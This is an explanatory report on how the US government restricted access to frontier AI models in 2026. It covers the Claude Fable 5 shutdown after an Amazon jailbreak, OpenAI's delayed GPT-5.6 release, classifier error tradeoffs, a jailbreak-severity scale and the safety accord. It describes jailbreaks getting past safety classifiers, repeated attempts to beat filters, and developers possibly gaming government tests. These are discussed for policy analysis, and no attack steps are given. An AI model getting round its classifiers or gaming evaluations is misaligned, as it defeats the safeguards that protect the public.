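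Leicht correctly predicted security restrictions but overestimated how much they would cover. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, are both open to the public. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2, to vetted organisations, while OpenAI reduces Astra's refusals for Daybreak Red. Both companies now restrict access mainly for dangerous kinds of work. Leicht also expected developers to act against distillation, and Fable 5 also sent requests related to it to the weaker model.

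This could change if a model's dangerous abilities were harder to separate from its useful ones. A safety classifier can usually distinguish a request for an exploit from a request for help with a tax return, but it has more trouble distinguishing defenders from attackers. Anthropic admitted when it launched Fable 5 that its cautious settings would block some legitimate security work. In biology, developers may have to vet far more people, because the same question might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to poison people.

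Ordinary subscribers can use the newest models, despite Leicht's fear that scarce compute might keep them out. But many can afford only light use, and Mythos Preview's output cost about six times as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5's did in late 2026. Leicht also points out that people need the best model when they compete with someone who has it. This applies especially to security, where an old model may miss the flaw that an attacker's newer one finds.

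His forecast about government was the first to come true, with the June order. He had also warned that intelligence agencies use unrepaired flaws for spying, so they have a reason to want early access and may prefer some flaws to stay open longer, which conflicts with the purpose of giving defenders a head start. The US government now helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access. A Brazilian company that wanted to test a power grid at that level would need a foreign company's approval and have to pass a review involving a foreign government.

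## The US order that cut off Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it switched the model off for everyone. During the shutdown, the government persuaded OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, from the public.

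| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down |
| 26 June | Some US organisations get Mythos 5 back; OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
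| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### The voluntary review

Under Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The tests and the threshold are classified. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, then work with officials to choose the first outside users, or "trusted partners". An earlier version had a 90-day window, as LaCasse reports in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*.

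The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Developers can refuse to take part, and the order specifically does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangers if major developers decline, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the time is too short.

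Officials had until 1 August to work out the details, so the procedure was not settled when Anthropic released Fable 5. But the government had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

### The directive of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic therefore could not have complied just by blocking foreign internet connections. It would have had to check each user's citizenship, and it had no reliable way to do that immediately. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

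Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. The Commerce Department often sends chip companies private letters requiring a licence to supply particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

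The letter also departed from the department's long-held view that remote use of software is not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to a bill in Congress that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that its existing powers may not have covered it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

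### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

The Commerce Department did not publish its reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that, the day before the order, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had got restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5. Officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. One rule the letter relied on concerns technology that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

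Anthropic replied that the reported jailbreak had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws in later tests. In one case, Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

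Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but it named the models and the task, so Amazon and the government could check the result. Officials still had reason to take the report seriously, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities it shared with Mythos 5. A minor jailbreak two days after release could have been a sign that a persistent attacker would get much further.

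But a ban on foreigners was a poor response to that danger. American criminals could have used the same jailbreak, and a foreign spy agency could have opened an account under an American name. Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps.

After two weeks of talks, the department let certain US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits to use it.

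### How a safety classifier works and what it costs

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Two months later, it could release Fable 5 publicly because it had improved its safety classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier detects a possible cyberattack, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before the release.

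A request to find flaws in a program might come from its owner or from a thief, so Anthropic's classifiers block ambiguous requests like this. As a safety margin, they also block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier may therefore only get the model to answer harmless requests within that margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

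The number of harmless requests a filter wrongly flags for each harmful one it catches depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would catch 990 harmful requests and flag 49,950 harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
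| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 990 | 49,950 |
| Let through | 10 | 949,050 |

The filter does well by both measures, yet 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A stricter setting that caught 999 harmful requests, nine more than now, but flagged 10% of harmless ones would block another 49,950 harmless requests, or 5,550 for each additional harmful one caught.

These errors would affect some users more than others. A request to debug a login page is more likely to be mistaken for a cyberattack than a request for a recipe. If all 49,950 mistakes fell on 100,000 programming requests, the best model would not answer about half of them. Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, so the loss is small for routine work and larger for problems that only the newer model can solve.

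The ten harmful requests that get through are also more serious than they may seem, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why developers also look for suspicious patterns across an account. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Customers therefore give up some privacy in exchange for public access, and keeping their data would be hard to reconcile with the private mode that Zuckerberg proposes.

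After the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it cannot replace the example's 99%, which covers all harmful requests. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic did not publish by how much. The company says CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

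A second check can reduce mistakes. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that when a classifier flags a risky answer from GPT-5.6, a larger model may review the conversation before the user sees the answer. Suppose such a reviewer looked at everything the first filter blocked in the example, released 90% of the harmless requests and kept 99% of the harmful ones blocked. The two checks would stop 980 harmful requests and only 4,995 harmless ones. Some answers would take longer, and running the reviewer would require extra compute.

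Anthropic has since reduced some of the burden on users. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the later Claude Opus 5 passes fewer requests to Opus 4.8 than Fable 5 did. *Claude Fable 5.2* mentions an update to Fable 5 that substantially reduced how often it mistakenly blocked biology requests.

### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute in June arose partly because developers and governments had no common way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four measures, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

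| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker, widely available tools can do the same | Even experts can work much faster |
| Breadth | It helps with one narrow task | It helps with many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known online |

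Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score low on capability gain and breadth. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would score high on breadth. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic expects someone eventually will.

The scale would have given officials and Anthropic something more specific to argue about than whether a jailbreak existed. But it had no agreed scores at which a developer must fix a problem or a government may suspend a model. The companies drafting the scale also sell AI, so they have an interest in low scores. A government would need its own testers to check the scores, and CAISI could do this.

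Measuring a jailbreak by capability gain has the same weakness as measuring marginal risk in the debate over open weights. As freely available models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower, even though attackers as a group have become more capable.

### OpenAI's delayed release

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American AI company. On 26 June, OpenAI offered the model to about 20 government-approved companies. The limit applied to all three versions, including Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model in stages but had not expected to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

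OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that this process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It also said that Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and did not reach the company's own threshold for critical cyber risk.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected this, saying no such permission was "required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

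The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement amounted to licensing in practice, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing supports this, because the government had shut down Anthropic's model two weeks earlier. OpenAI could legally have refused, but any company in its position would have worried about the consequences.

The 13-day delay gave the government time to run tests but gave defenders very little time, since dealing with even one serious flaw normally takes more than two months. To protect the public from a new hacking tool, a delay would have to be longer or follow an earlier release to people who could repair important software.

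### Allies without an exemption

Britain asked for its citizens and companies to keep their access to Anthropic's models, but Washington reportedly replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical" (story reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026).

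The official's reason for not exempting Britain was that the government wanted the models to be safe for users everywhere. If the safeguards were faulty, exempting Britain would have made little sense, but so would exempting Americans, whom the order allowed to keep using the models.

Rose, Rinke and Payne's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reports that G7 leaders, at their summit in France that week, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls before they had any such arrangement. Fable 5 came back worldwide, but Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) adds that the department kept the power to withdraw access again.

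The order also damaged the administration's own plan to persuade other countries to build on American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that officials no longer seemed to care about the strategy behind the plan (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Kerry (*The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, 2026) expects the plan to become harder to carry out because other countries want AI of their own. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House, objects to both the ban and the government's repeated changes of course.

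A foreign business could probably tolerate three weeks without Fable 5, because Anthropic's older models still worked. The lasting harm is that the business now has to plan for another interruption. Leicht suggested Chinese open-weight models as a backup for some uses, but added that no other country, including China, was close enough to the US in chips and data centres to make the administration reconsider.

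### Who chooses the first users

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the government was taking over decisions about which companies get the newest models first. The report, reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter. One of them said AI developers would need explicit approval for their partners. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of Glasswing and Daybreak themselves.

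The new system would reportedly work through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the administration had launched that week under the June order. Its official purpose is to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes distributed, which could help with the backlog that followed the Mythos release. A White House official told CNBC that companies still made all release decisions and that working with the government was voluntary.

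CNBC's sources were anonymous, but the approved list for GPT-5.6 makes their account credible. The extent of the change is less clear. In late 2026, both developers still ran their own access programmes, and Anthropic described a joint review with the government only for its highest tier. Officials may have had more influence in private, especially over who could use a model before its public release.

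Companies that wanted to join those users had trouble finding out how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about the programme outside the administration. Officials reportedly completed the framework for reviewing models in early August but kept it secret. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

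On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. The 28 organisations that signed it ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but wanted the standards and procedures made public because a government that sees models first can also restrict everyone else's access. They also feared that rules known only to the largest developers would disadvantage smaller and open-source ones.

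### The argument over federal review

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, criticised both Anthropic and the restrictions. The day after the shutdown, he accused the company of releasing Fable 5 recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Two weeks later, he warned that limiting access to American models would undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports. When the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July, he argued that the rest of the world would not follow America's rules.

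Someone can think that one company was careless and still not want the government to review every release. But if a reckless release is possible, someone has to be able to stop it, and Sacks's later warning doesn't solve that problem. His point about China is strongest for customers, who may switch to a supplier they consider more reliable. It is weaker for research, because a developer can keep using a model internally while the public waits. The delays of June and July were also short compared with the four to seven months that open models trailed closed ones in hacking. Delays would matter much more if each new model had to wait for months.

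Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical evidence. Such a process would have required the Commerce Department to explain its decision in June and given Anthropic a way to respond. OpenAI also accepts testing and wants a repeatable process, but it puts more weight on reaching the general public quickly. Both companies can afford staff to deal with government testers, but smaller competitors may find such rules much harder to meet.

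Supporters of review can point out that Anthropic improved its safeguards after outsiders found a weakness. But Amazon found that weakness within days of the release, even though the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours beforehand. A 30-day review can catch serious problems, but it can't replace monitoring and quick repairs after release. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that developers might also learn to game the government's tests.

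If the government is to have this power, it should probably be able to act quickly against a dangerous model, but should have to give its evidence to the developer and an independent reviewer within days. It could also require a stricter classifier or suspend one risky function before shutting down a whole model. In June, either measure might have dealt with the reported jailbreak without taking Fable 5 away from people who used it for ordinary work.

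### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Its main parts are internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

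The companies set themselves a first deadline of 31 December. By then, each is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

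None of these commitments governs who may use a model. They don't guarantee access for the public or for allies, set criteria for choosing trusted partners, or limit the Commerce Department's power to issue another order like the one in June. The audits could still affect access indirectly. A company might delay a public release if an auditor found its classifier too weak, and officials would have less reason to demand a delay if the auditor confirmed that the classifier worked.
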